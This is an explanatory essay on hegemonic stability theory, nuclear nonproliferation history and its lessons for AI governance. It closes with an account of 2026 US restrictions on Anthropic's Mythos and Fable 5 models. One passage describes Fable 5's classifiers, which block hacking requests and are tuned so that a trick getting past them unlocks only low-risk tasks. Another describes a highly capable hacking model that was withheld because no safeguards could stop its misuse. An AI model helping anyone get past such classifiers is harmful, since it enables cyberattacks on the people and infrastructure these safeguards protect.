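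Robert Keohane, who named hegemonic stability theory in 1980 but did not believe it, argues in *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) that international rules can outlast the power that made them because they are easier to maintain than to create. Creating them takes strong shared interests or a dominant state. Once the rules exist, governments know what to expect of each other and are used to working together, so they can keep cooperating under conditions in which they would never have started.

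### The record in trade and money

Krasner tested the theory on a century and a half of trade. He judged openness by tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and how much countries concentrated their trade within their own regional blocs. The theory explained three of the six periods he studied.

| Period | Position of the leading state | What happened to trade | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
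| 1820–1879 | Britain rising | It opened | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain starting to decline | It closed somewhat | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain declining further | It opened | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States strongest | It closed | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States dominant | It opened | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States declining | It stayed mostly open | No |

He attributed the failures to past policies that had strengthened particular groups at home, which stopped Britain and the United States from changing course when their national interests changed. The United States may also have been too small to lead between the wars. Its share of world trade was only 26 percent larger than its nearest competitor's, whereas Britain's share in the late 19th century had been about twice its nearest competitor's.

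A recent test supports the theory. *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses 77,000 international agreements from 1800 to 2020 to measure how closely governments' policies were aligned. It finds that hegemons spurred treaty-making, and that trade between two countries tended to rise after they signed treaties. *How superpowers shape trade* (Phillips and Martin, 2025) reports that treaty-signing has since fallen about as sharply as it did during the world wars. The theory would predict such a fall as China catches up with the United States. But a count of treaties can't show who gained from them, and the data cover only two hegemons, which is a small sample.

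The decades after 1960 are the best evidence against the theory that open trade depends on a dominant state. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, found that the American share of the rich market economies' output fell from 58 percent in 1953 to 40 percent in 1970, then stayed there. Trade still grew from 10 to 22 percent of American output between 1952 and 1987, and from 29 to 58 percent of West Germany's, when the theory predicts it should have become less open. Net international bank lending also rose, from $12 billion in 1964 to nearly $1.5 trillion in 1985.

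Webb and Krasner consider two defenses of the theory. The United States may have remained a hegemon all along, or the effects of its decline may have been slow to appear. Both are possible. Cohen thinks the supposed decline was greatly exaggerated, and Keohane later conceded that the title of his book, *After Hegemony*, had been premature. But if scholars can decide afterwards whether a country was a hegemon, or how long the delay should be, almost any outcome will fit the theory.

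Monetary history doesn't support a simple version of the theory either. Barry Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* examines the gold standard before 1914, the interwar arrangements and the dollar-based system that lasted until 1971, looking separately at how each began, worked and collapsed. Cohen reports that Eichengreen found evidence on both sides, and that a dominant state seemed neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable system.

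The theory therefore explains fairly well how some orders began but does a poor job of explaining why they lasted, roughly as Keohane would expect.

### A public good or a club

A restriction that keeps terrorists from using a model to design a pathogen is a public good as Kindleberger, Olson and Snidal define the term, though they were not writing about AI and applying their definitions to it is an inference. Preventing a pandemic protects Kenya as well as the United States, and Kenya's protection does not reduce anyone else's.

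The leader can give some parties access to a restricted model and refuse others, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Economists call such a benefit a *club good*, because members can share it without using it up but can exclude outsiders. The same restriction can also make everyone safer if fewer attackers have the model, though only members can use it for defense.

How much of the benefit is public depends on the danger. Most of the benefit of protection against a pandemic is public, but with hacking much more of it goes to the club, because a government or bank with its own software needs the tool itself to protect it. Snidal's point about exclusion therefore weakens a leader's claim to be protecting everyone from hackers much more than the same claim about pandemics.

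A club can also help supply a public good. Olson thought groups could overcome free riding with *selective incentives*, private rewards that go only to those who contribute. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would use such an incentive, since countries would get advanced chips only if they regulated AI safely at home. Trade negotiators did something similar in the 1970s when they wrote codes on non-tariff trade barriers and, as Webb and Krasner note, gave the benefits only to countries that signed.

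A club's leader can demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety. It might offer chips in return for a military base, or for a promise to buy its companies' software. A developing country might still accept, just as a small state accepts the terms of a much larger trading partner, but the rules would then reflect the leader's bargaining power more than any shared danger.

Enforcing the rules creates another free-rider problem. Hausken and Plümper note that when an agreement is costly to enforce, enforcement becomes a public good too. If the Netherlands refuses to sell a chipmaking machine to a company that would break the rules, every member of the club is safer, but only a Dutch company loses the sale. Each member would rather the others refuse such sales. This is a good reason to expect a dominant state to do much of the enforcing and to press its allies to do the rest.

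Some writers would rather have all countries supply the rules together. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes putting the United Nations at the center of AI governance and examines how "technological blockades" affect cooperation. Olson's reasoning suggests that this would be difficult, because most of the United Nations' 193 members would receive so little of the benefit that they would have almost no reason to contribute. The United Nations could still give smaller countries a voice in rules that a few large ones supplied.

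### What a shrinking lead would change

Olson's condition depends on how much a state gains from a restriction, which has little to do with the size of its lead in AI. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it would also suffer about a quarter of the losses from a pandemic, it should be willing to pay alone for any restriction that costs less than a quarter of the harm prevented worldwide. A severe pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, so most plausible restrictions would meet this condition, even if Chinese models caught up with American ones.

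However, the state would become less able to supply the restriction. Kindleberger's hegemon could lend money in a crisis whether or not other countries did, but a state can't keep a dangerous model scarce by itself if a company elsewhere publishes one just as capable. Economists call this a *weakest-link* good, because everyone's protection depends on whoever does least. As the state's lead shrinks, more developers could undo the restriction by publishing such a model.

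The arithmetic then changes. Suppose the good is still worth 100 to the world, but appears only if the United States and China each spend 25 on guarding their models. The United States receives 40 percent of the benefit and China 20 percent. China would pay 25 to get 20, so it refuses, and the American money is wasted. The United States could offer China a payment, perhaps in the form of chips or lower tariffs. Anything between 5 and 15 would leave both better off. A threat could also work if refusing would cost China more than 5. (The numbers are invented.)

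This suggests that a shrinking lead should push the United States away from acting alone and toward bargains or threats. Snidal would see some good in this, because a capable country can no longer assume that the hegemon will handle the problem. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but what they have agreed to so far falls well short of what either would need to spend in this example.

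Krasner's account of trade suggests a less cooperative response. He expected a hegemon to favor openness while it was pulling ahead. In the long run, openness can give competitors the knowledge to build their own industries, and even a very large state can escape this only by keeping its technological lead. If the same holds for AI, a leader will share freely while it feels safe and start to close its markets when rivals get close. The American chip controls of 2022 fit this prediction, but the December 2025 decision to sell China a stronger chip does not.

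The world may also split into two blocs, each with its own rules, instead of sharing one order. Webb and Krasner point out that economic cooperation after 1945 took place within the American bloc and excluded the Soviet one. Rival powers each care whether the other gains more, so either may turn down a deal that would benefit both. If the world were divided between American and Chinese AI, both blocs could have strict rules and terrorists could still use AI from whichever was less strict.

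If rules are easier to maintain than to create, as Keohane argues, a leading state has a reason to set up a chip registry or an inspection agency early, while it can still persuade or force others to join. This too is an inference, and it assumes that the rules would keep enough support to survive. Members that joined only under threat would probably leave once the threat weakened.

### Whether a bid for dominance makes others resist

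Some people in AI have applied the theory, usually without naming it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States must lead and use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that keeping chips from China might leave only the United States and its allies with the strongest models, and that this temporary lead might become lasting.

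An older idea in international relations is that weaker states *balance* against a strong one by arming themselves or joining forces to keep it from dominating them. If this is right, trying to become a hegemon could produce the conflict a hegemon is supposed to prevent. Gilpin expected any hegemon's order to face such conflict eventually, because he thought the most powerful states set the rules to suit themselves and rising states try to change them for as long as the gains exceed the costs.

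States do not always balance against the most powerful country. Western Europe allied itself with the United States in the Cold War even though the Soviet Union was the weaker superpower, and no large coalition formed against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. The political scientist Stephen Walt explained such choices by arguing that states balance against threats, which depend on a country's location and intentions as well as its power. By this reasoning, a leading AI power that used restrictions mainly to stop terrorists would provoke less resistance than one that used the same restrictions to weaken its rivals.

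AI may make the problem worse than it was in trade. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an early lead could keep growing, because better AI helps build still better AI, until others have practically no chance of catching up. A country that falls behind in trade can try again in ten years, but a government that expected to fall behind in AI for good would have reason to resist early, while it still could. The leader would then have less time to show that it means no harm.

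The paper argues that states would therefore want guarantees. One kind would guarantee that AI development won't significantly change the balance among the major powers. A less demanding kind would allow the balance to shift but protect each state's sovereignty, especially its ability to deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The lasting advantage Amodei describes would by definition violate the first guarantee, though it might be compatible with the second.

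A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), proposes to back such promises with devices built into AI hardware. In one version, the devices would only verify how an owner was using the chips, and governments would respond to violations. In another, the devices would automatically enforce rules that many governments had agreed on. According to the paper, it would be hard for one state to use these rules for its own political goals, so smaller states could trust a powerful state's guarantees. The paper presents the scheme as suitable only if AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology.

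Such devices would do much of the enforcement that Kindleberger's followers assign to a hegemon. But getting them into nearly all the world's AI data centers would probably take a dominant state with power over the chipmakers, even if the scheme could later run without one. China would also have to believe that devices from its rival's suppliers contained no hidden way to switch its chips off.

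## Whether the nuclear powers' shared interest slowed the spread of the bomb

The United States and the Soviet Union had good reason to distrust each other, but in the 1960s they agreed to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. The weapons then spread much less than people had feared. Scheinman (2021) recalls predictions from that decade that 20 to 25 states could soon have them. More than 30 states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, by the political scientist Philipp Bleek's count, but only ten built them. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The tenth, South Africa, built six and took them apart. Scholars disagree about how much of this restraint the superpowers caused.

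### A treaty with two classes of member

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a state without the bomb.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear members, most of which never had nuclear weapons, promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. In return they get access to nuclear technology for peaceful uses. The five nuclear powers in the treaty promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. Under Article VI they must also negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

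The Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains that the terms were unequal because nobody could force the nuclear powers to disarm or the other countries to give up their right to build a bomb, so the rules had to satisfy both groups. Almost every country eventually joined the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea joined but withdrew in 2003.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also stayed out for many years. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, from the magazine *Asterisk*, compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence." If the treaty slowed the spread of the bomb in the 1970s, much of that effect must have come from something besides its text.

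### How a cartel and a bargain fit together

Historians usually describe the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain in which countries without the bomb agreed not to build it in exchange for technology and a promise of disarmament. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that neither the cartel nor the bargain could have worked without the other.

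A cartel of superpowers would lose more than it gained by coercing every country. Suppose the superpowers together gain 50 from stopping the spread of the bomb and lose 5 for each country they coerce (these numbers are invented). They can coerce up to ten countries without losing more than they gain, but not 40. Most countries therefore have to comply willingly, and many will do so only if they expect someone to stop their neighbors. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that his country could build a bomb quickly and easily. He didn't want to, but he said the decision would depend on whether West Germany got one.

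The superpowers also had to restrain themselves, because each could gain by giving its allies nuclear weapons. Suppose that when a superpower does this, it gains 3 and its rival loses 3, but the superpower also loses 2 because allies with their own bombs no longer do as they are told. The table gives the American payoff first and the Soviet payoff second.

| | Soviet Union arms no one | Soviet Union arms its allies |
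|---|---|---|
| United States arms no one | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| United States arms its allies | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each superpower does better in the short run by giving its allies nuclear weapons, whatever the other does. But if both do it, their advantages cancel out and each has less influence over its own side. Both would prefer that neither did, but each will hold back only while the other does.

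Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned from experience that they shared an interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. In the 1950s each saw advantages in letting certain allies have the bomb. France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964, and both became much more troublesome to their patrons. The superpowers then agreed, partly in private, to enforce a general ban. Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" because the two sometimes disguised it and because it disadvantaged other states.

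They tested the theory on cases in which countries failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and recorded how each superpower reacted. The theory predicted that both superpowers would press such countries, including their own friends, and that neither would shelter a client. The data supported these predictions. In a later review forum (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Coe said that after the mid-1960s the United States had opposed every state getting the bomb, even states that aroused suspicion but never pursued it.

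In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States delayed an open nuclear test by South Africa but did not stop its weapons program. A Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington. Western governments then pressed South Africa, which called off the test but went on to build its bombs in secret.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement reduced proliferation substantially, contrary to earlier studies. Earlier studies might have missed the effect because a comparison of members with nonmembers can't detect a benefit that both groups share. Countries outside the treaty also benefit, since they have less need of a bomb if their neighbors have none. But such a comparison can also overstate the treaty's effect, because countries that never wanted a bomb were the quickest to join.

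### Whether the two sides enforced the ban

The nuclear powers could oppose a country's bomb without doing much to stop it. In the same forum, the historian Jayita Sarkar lists cases in which the United States did little. The Johnson administration decided in 1966 to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions. President Carter allowed shipments of nuclear fuel to India after a 1978 law had tightened export rules. The US government stayed silent in 1979 when a satellite detected what may have been a South African nuclear test carried out with Israeli help.

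Pakistan is the clearest exception. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army and gave it military aid while its nuclear program went ahead. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown said of American objections to the program that "we will now set that aside for the time being." The United States still asked Pakistan not to test a weapon or announce that it had one, as it had asked Israel. These requests may have kept other countries from seeking the bomb, but Pakistan and Israel still ended up with it.

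The historian Leopoldo Nuti raises a deeper objection in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. He doubts that trouble with France and China caused the superpowers to cooperate. By the early 1960s the Soviet Union was becoming able to strike American cities, and crises over Berlin and Cuba had frightened both governments. They needed to stabilize Europe, above all by keeping the bomb from West Germany. Nuti thinks the joint effort against proliferation resulted partly from this new relationship rather than causing it.

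Nuti concludes that both superpowers fought proliferation only when they had nothing more urgent to do, and he cites Soviet documents that fit this account. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations explained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was aimed at West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a device in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it. West Germany had accepted the treaty by then, and a nuclear India could help balance China.

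The timing doesn't settle who is right. Coe points out that President Kennedy began discouraging allies from getting the bomb in 1961, after the French test and well before the Chinese one. But the Soviet threat to American cities was growing in the same years. The two explanations may also be linked, since an ally with its own bomb is most dangerous to a patron that could be destroyed in a war the ally starts. If Nuti is mostly right, rivals who share an interest in denying others the bomb will enforce that denial only after they have decided to coexist.

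### States that needed little persuading

The superpowers deserve less credit if most countries never wanted the bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that to get the bomb, a country needs both a serious threat to its security and an opportunity to build a weapon before an enemy or an ally stops it. Few countries have had both. They open with a remark by Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." At the time, his navy was secretly learning to enrich uranium for submarines, so even a government that sees no threat may want to keep open the option of building a bomb.

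Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains how the superpowers dealt with countries that wanted the bomb to different degrees. He models the treaty as a contract in which the nuclear powers buy restraint. Let *z* be what a country would gain over its local rival by having the bomb, *c* the cost of building it, *a* the reward for joining the treaty and *d* the penalty for staying out. The country joins if

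*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*

Suppose, as an invented example, that the bomb costs 4, the penalty is 1 and the treaty's ordinary benefits are worth 2. Every country with a *z* of 7 or less will join. A country with a stronger rivalry, and a *z* of 10, needs a reward of 5. If ten countries out of a hundred have a *z* of 10, offering everybody 5 would cost the nuclear powers 500. Giving those ten countries 5 and the other 90 countries 2 would cost 230, which is far cheaper as long as the ten separate negotiations do not cost too much. A country with a *z* of 30 would need a reward of 25, so the nuclear powers might do better to leave it out and punish it.

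The history follows this pattern. Mexico, Senegal and several other countries at peace with their neighbors ratified the treaty quickly, and Verdier thinks they would have settled for less than it gave them. The United States had promised to defend NATO members. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb, but dropped the plan when the United States threatened to cut off supplies for a reactor and promised to keep troops in the country. India, Pakistan and Israel took the threats from their enemies so seriously that they accepted none of the offers they received.

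Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single actor, so his model explains how they allocated rewards and threats but not why two enemies agreed to share the burden of limiting the bomb's spread. Coe and Vaynman try to explain that agreement.

Promises alone did not always restrain even close allies. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany from 1954 to 1969, suggests that the United States may also have had to threaten to abandon the country. The threat was credible because West Germany depended on American troops.

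Nicholas Miller, whose book *Stopping the Bomb* was the subject of the 2019 forum, found the same thing about sanctions. Sanctions stopped a weapons program that had already begun in only 3 of 22 cases. But countries that depended on the United States mostly did not start one, especially after Congress made sanctions more certain in the 1970s. Those that did, such as North Korea, had the least to lose. Bell (2023) similarly attributes much of the success to American power and to a domestic consensus that made American commitments last.

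This evidence suggests that American pressure mattered a great deal, but it supports collusion less strongly, because the United States might have restrained its own dependents without Soviet help. Coe replies that the United States could not have kept the bomb from its friends for long if the Soviet Union had been giving it to their enemies. A committee that advised President Johnson reached a similar conclusion in 1965.

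About 20 countries looked into the bomb but did not build one. Some would have stopped even without pressure from the superpowers, because the weapon was expensive or the threat faded. That pressure may also have kept other countries from looking into the bomb at all, and those countries aren't among the 20. The pressure plausibly reduced the number of nuclear states by ten or so, but nobody can prove this because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

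### Who sells the technology, and who has most to lose

A country that wants the bomb usually needs foreign technology. Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that the bomb's spread depends largely on how hard suppliers compete to sell that technology. A supplier that insists on strict conditions may lose the sale to one that doesn't. Buyers can exploit this by playing suppliers against each other, and their bargaining position improves quickly as more suppliers enter the market. With ten possible suppliers, a buyer that plays four against each other at a time has 210 combinations.

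The great powers can stop this competition by limiting what suppliers sell. Gheorghe expects this to work best with one great power and worst with several. With two, she expects success to depend on how bitter their rivalry is. She divides the years from 1945 to 2014 into three periods.

| Period | Great powers | States that got the bomb | Average time between new nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|
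| 1945–1974 | Two, in bitter rivalry | 7 | About 4 years |
| 1975–1990 | Two, on better terms | 2 | 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1, while South Africa disarmed | 24 years |

The slowdown fits her theory, but it would also have occurred if the countries with the most money and the strongest motives had built the bomb first. The middle period fits less well than the table suggests, because relations between the superpowers were terrible in the early 1980s. Pakistan made much of its progress then while the United States ignored it, as her theory would predict for a bitter rivalry.

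India's test in 1974 showed that exports for peaceful use could help a country build a bomb. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for research. The next year, the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions. Sarkar doubts that the group achieved much at first, because most of the equipment had civilian uses and French and West German companies wanted to sell it. But the group did let a superpower object to an ally's exports without appearing to want the contract for itself.

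In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, asked which states give the most dangerous kinds of nuclear help, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material or plants that can make it. His findings bear on the claim that strong states lose most from the spread of an equalizer. He found that a state is less likely to help a country where it could fight a war, because a bomb there would take away its freedom to intervene. It is more likely to help an enemy's enemy, and to help when it doesn't depend on a superpower that might object. France, for example, secretly helped Israel in the late 1950s, when both were hostile to Egypt and France had little power left in the region to lose.

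Kroenig's finding is good evidence for the equalizer argument because he compared suppliers with different amounts to lose. But it rests on few cases, and one of the most important fits it poorly. The Soviet Union was able to fight on Chinese territory, yet it gave China a great deal of nuclear help in the late 1950s. The two had a common enemy in the United States, and the Soviet government soon regretted the help and ended it.

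American officials said openly that they feared losing their advantage. In a 1992 strategic planning document, quoted in the journal American Affairs, they warned that unchecked proliferation could tempt Germany, Japan and other industrial powers to get nuclear weapons, which might start them toward global competition. The historian Francis Gavin, whose article Maddux's forum reviewed, argues that the United States fought proliferation to protect its own interests and that any gain in global security was a welcome by-product. Countries that never faced a nuclear-armed neighbor still benefited.

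### What the nuclear states gave up

The five recognized nuclear states gave up very little in the first two decades of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the treaty took effect, and about 70,000 in 1986. The total then fell to around 12,000, a cut of more than 80 percent. Most of that cut happened because the end of the Cold War made huge arsenals pointless. It is hard to find a large cut that either superpower made because Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, required it.

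The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries without the bomb some leverage in 1995, when its initial 25-year term ended and members had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent, and in a parallel decision called for a treaty banning nuclear tests. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, after several years in which the United States and Russia agreed to cut their long-range weapons and brought short-range ones home. But the US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, and it has never come into force. By then, the countries without the bomb could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse.

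The treaty's double standard has caused resentment from the start. According to American Affairs, the West German politician Franz Josef Strauss called the treaty a "new Versailles of cosmic dimensions," a reference to the treaty that punished Germany after the First World War. West Germany accepted the nuclear treaty only after winning concessions that left some of its options open. Verdier notes that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm has been a sticking point at every conference to review the treaty.

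There is little sign that resentment led countries to break the rules. Iraq, Libya and North Korea cheated because they wanted weapons, and they would probably have wanted them even if the five recognized nuclear powers had disarmed faster. India complained loudly about discrimination, but it also bordered a nuclear-armed China. Resentment did clearer damage to efforts to tighten the rules. Brazil has refused the more intrusive inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced in the 1990s, and has said in its defense strategy that it will accept no further restrictions until the nuclear states make progress on disarmament.

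Frustrated governments have also written their own treaty, a complete ban on nuclear weapons that 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017. Its members' first review conference, held in late 2026, ended with a joint declaration, according to Nippon.com's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off setting up a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). No country with nuclear weapons has joined. The ban's supporters have stayed in the older treaty, so their protest has not yet weakened that treaty's central rule.

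### Superpower cooperation in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Its end removes the best evidence the two countries could offer that they were keeping their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to work toward disarmament, though that treaty still bars them from giving bombs to others.

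Three months later, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York for four weeks and failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear plants under international inspection. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime."

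That may be too gloomy. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that each of the three conferences stalled over a single regional dispute. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its army had occupied. Members still generally support the treaty, and none has left since North Korea. But in two of these failures, one of the treaty's original sponsors blocked a text that most other members would have accepted, which is a bad sign for a system built on the sponsors' cooperation. In November 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found members divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

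Enforcement had become harder well before this. According to Ford, China kept the UN Security Council from acting on North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the first North Korean test three years later. China did not want North Korea to have the bomb, but it apparently feared chaos on its border more. With three major powers, any one can protect an offender, and each has different neighbors to worry about.

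Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, thinks that cooperating against proliferation still serves the United States, Russia and China, and that a three-way arms race would undermine this cooperation. The payoffs in the earlier table partly support this view, since all three would lose influence if their allies had bombs, but they also show why each is tempted to defect. American specialists are again discussing whether one or a few allies should get the bomb. According to the foreword to a paper by Hoell (2026), published by a research center at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, the reasoning is that an enemy might be able to deter one nuclear-armed country but not two or more acting together. The foreword also acknowledges that the damage to nonproliferation would probably be far-reaching. Washington and Moscow reasoned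 similarly in the 1950s, before deciding that this approach hurt them both.

### What carries over to AI

Two features of the nuclear case apply fairly well to AI. A few leaders control the frontier, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of it, and both countries fear what terrorists could do with the most dangerous capabilities. The temptation to arm one's friends also has a parallel, because a government that lets its companies publish or export powerful models may gain users and allies. But if both governments do this, neither can control who else gets the models. Kroenig's finding suggests that the country with less to lose from their spread will be more willing to supply them, and for now that is probably China.

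Model weights are very different from enriched uranium because a country that gives them away still has them. Chips are more like uranium, since a country that gives them away has fewer left.

Nuclear programs were also slow and hard to hide. The superpowers had time to notice a reactor or a test site, compare intelligence and put pressure on a government that depended on them for trade or protection. A criminal group that downloads an AI model doesn't depend on foreign governments in this way. Governments could still press each other to control their own companies, so the nuclear experience is more useful for preventing model releases than for dealing with them afterwards.

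Willing compliance may be the hardest part of nuclear nonproliferation to reproduce with AI. Most countries could give up the bomb because they had little use for one, and the treaty let them keep the reactors they did want. Few will give up advanced AI on those terms, and its useful abilities are hard to separate from the dangerous ones. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, enforcement becomes too expensive when there are many holdouts. A ban on frontier AI for everyone but the leaders would create dozens of holdouts, but a ban on a few abilities that hardly any government wants others to have might create very few.

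The superpowers also had years to learn from their mistakes. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 19 years later, after two major crises and after three more states had built the bomb. The leading AI powers have less time, because open-weight models now match the best closed models within months.

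## What the 2026 US restrictions on frontier models achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was unusually good at hacking, but gave access to organizations that could repair important software. In June, the US government barred all foreigners from using the model's successors, then lifted the ban after 18 days. Anthropic's restriction probably made some widely used software safer. There is little evidence that the government's restriction did, and it deprived American allies of tools they were using or expected to use for defense.

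### Anthropic's limited release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up from earlier ones, and it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

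The company decided who got the model. Two weeks after the announcement, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, still had no access, although other government agencies did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

On June 2 Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

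### The June order and the launch of Fable 5

Officials disagreed about how to respond to Mythos. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, wanted companies to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, as drug makers do with medicines. People close to Silicon Valley objected, and the executive order that Trump signed on June 2 made participation voluntary. Developers are invited to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

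The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking ability. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the results would determine which models the voluntary scheme covered. The order expressly disclaimed any power to require licenses for AI models, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted, but the Commerce Department required one ten days later.

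On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had few safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with many more safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block hacking requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got past them would usually unlock only low-risk tasks.

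Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that its safeguards were not yet good enough for a general release. It says it doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have become good enough by then. A skeptic could reply that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and so had a reason to judge them adequate. But Fable 5 went through outside testing, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved its release.

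### How an export control reached a hosted model

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell an individual company privately that it needs a license for particular exports, and it can send them without publishing a rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that he also did not need agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

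Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The first, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The second lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

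Both powers apply to exports, and it was unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because it hosted the models and its customers never received a copy. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export unless the user also receives the underlying technology or code. In his letter, Lutnick instead treated access to the model as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

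Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about a few countries' military intelligence services to require licenses for every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The letter therefore covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

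After two weeks of negotiation, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26 that exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, which stayed offline. Lutnick noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

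OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said that officials had requested the limited release and that it was a short-term step. But companies find it hard to refuse a request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's best products.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, citing his department's evaluation of the risks they "now presented," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

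### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

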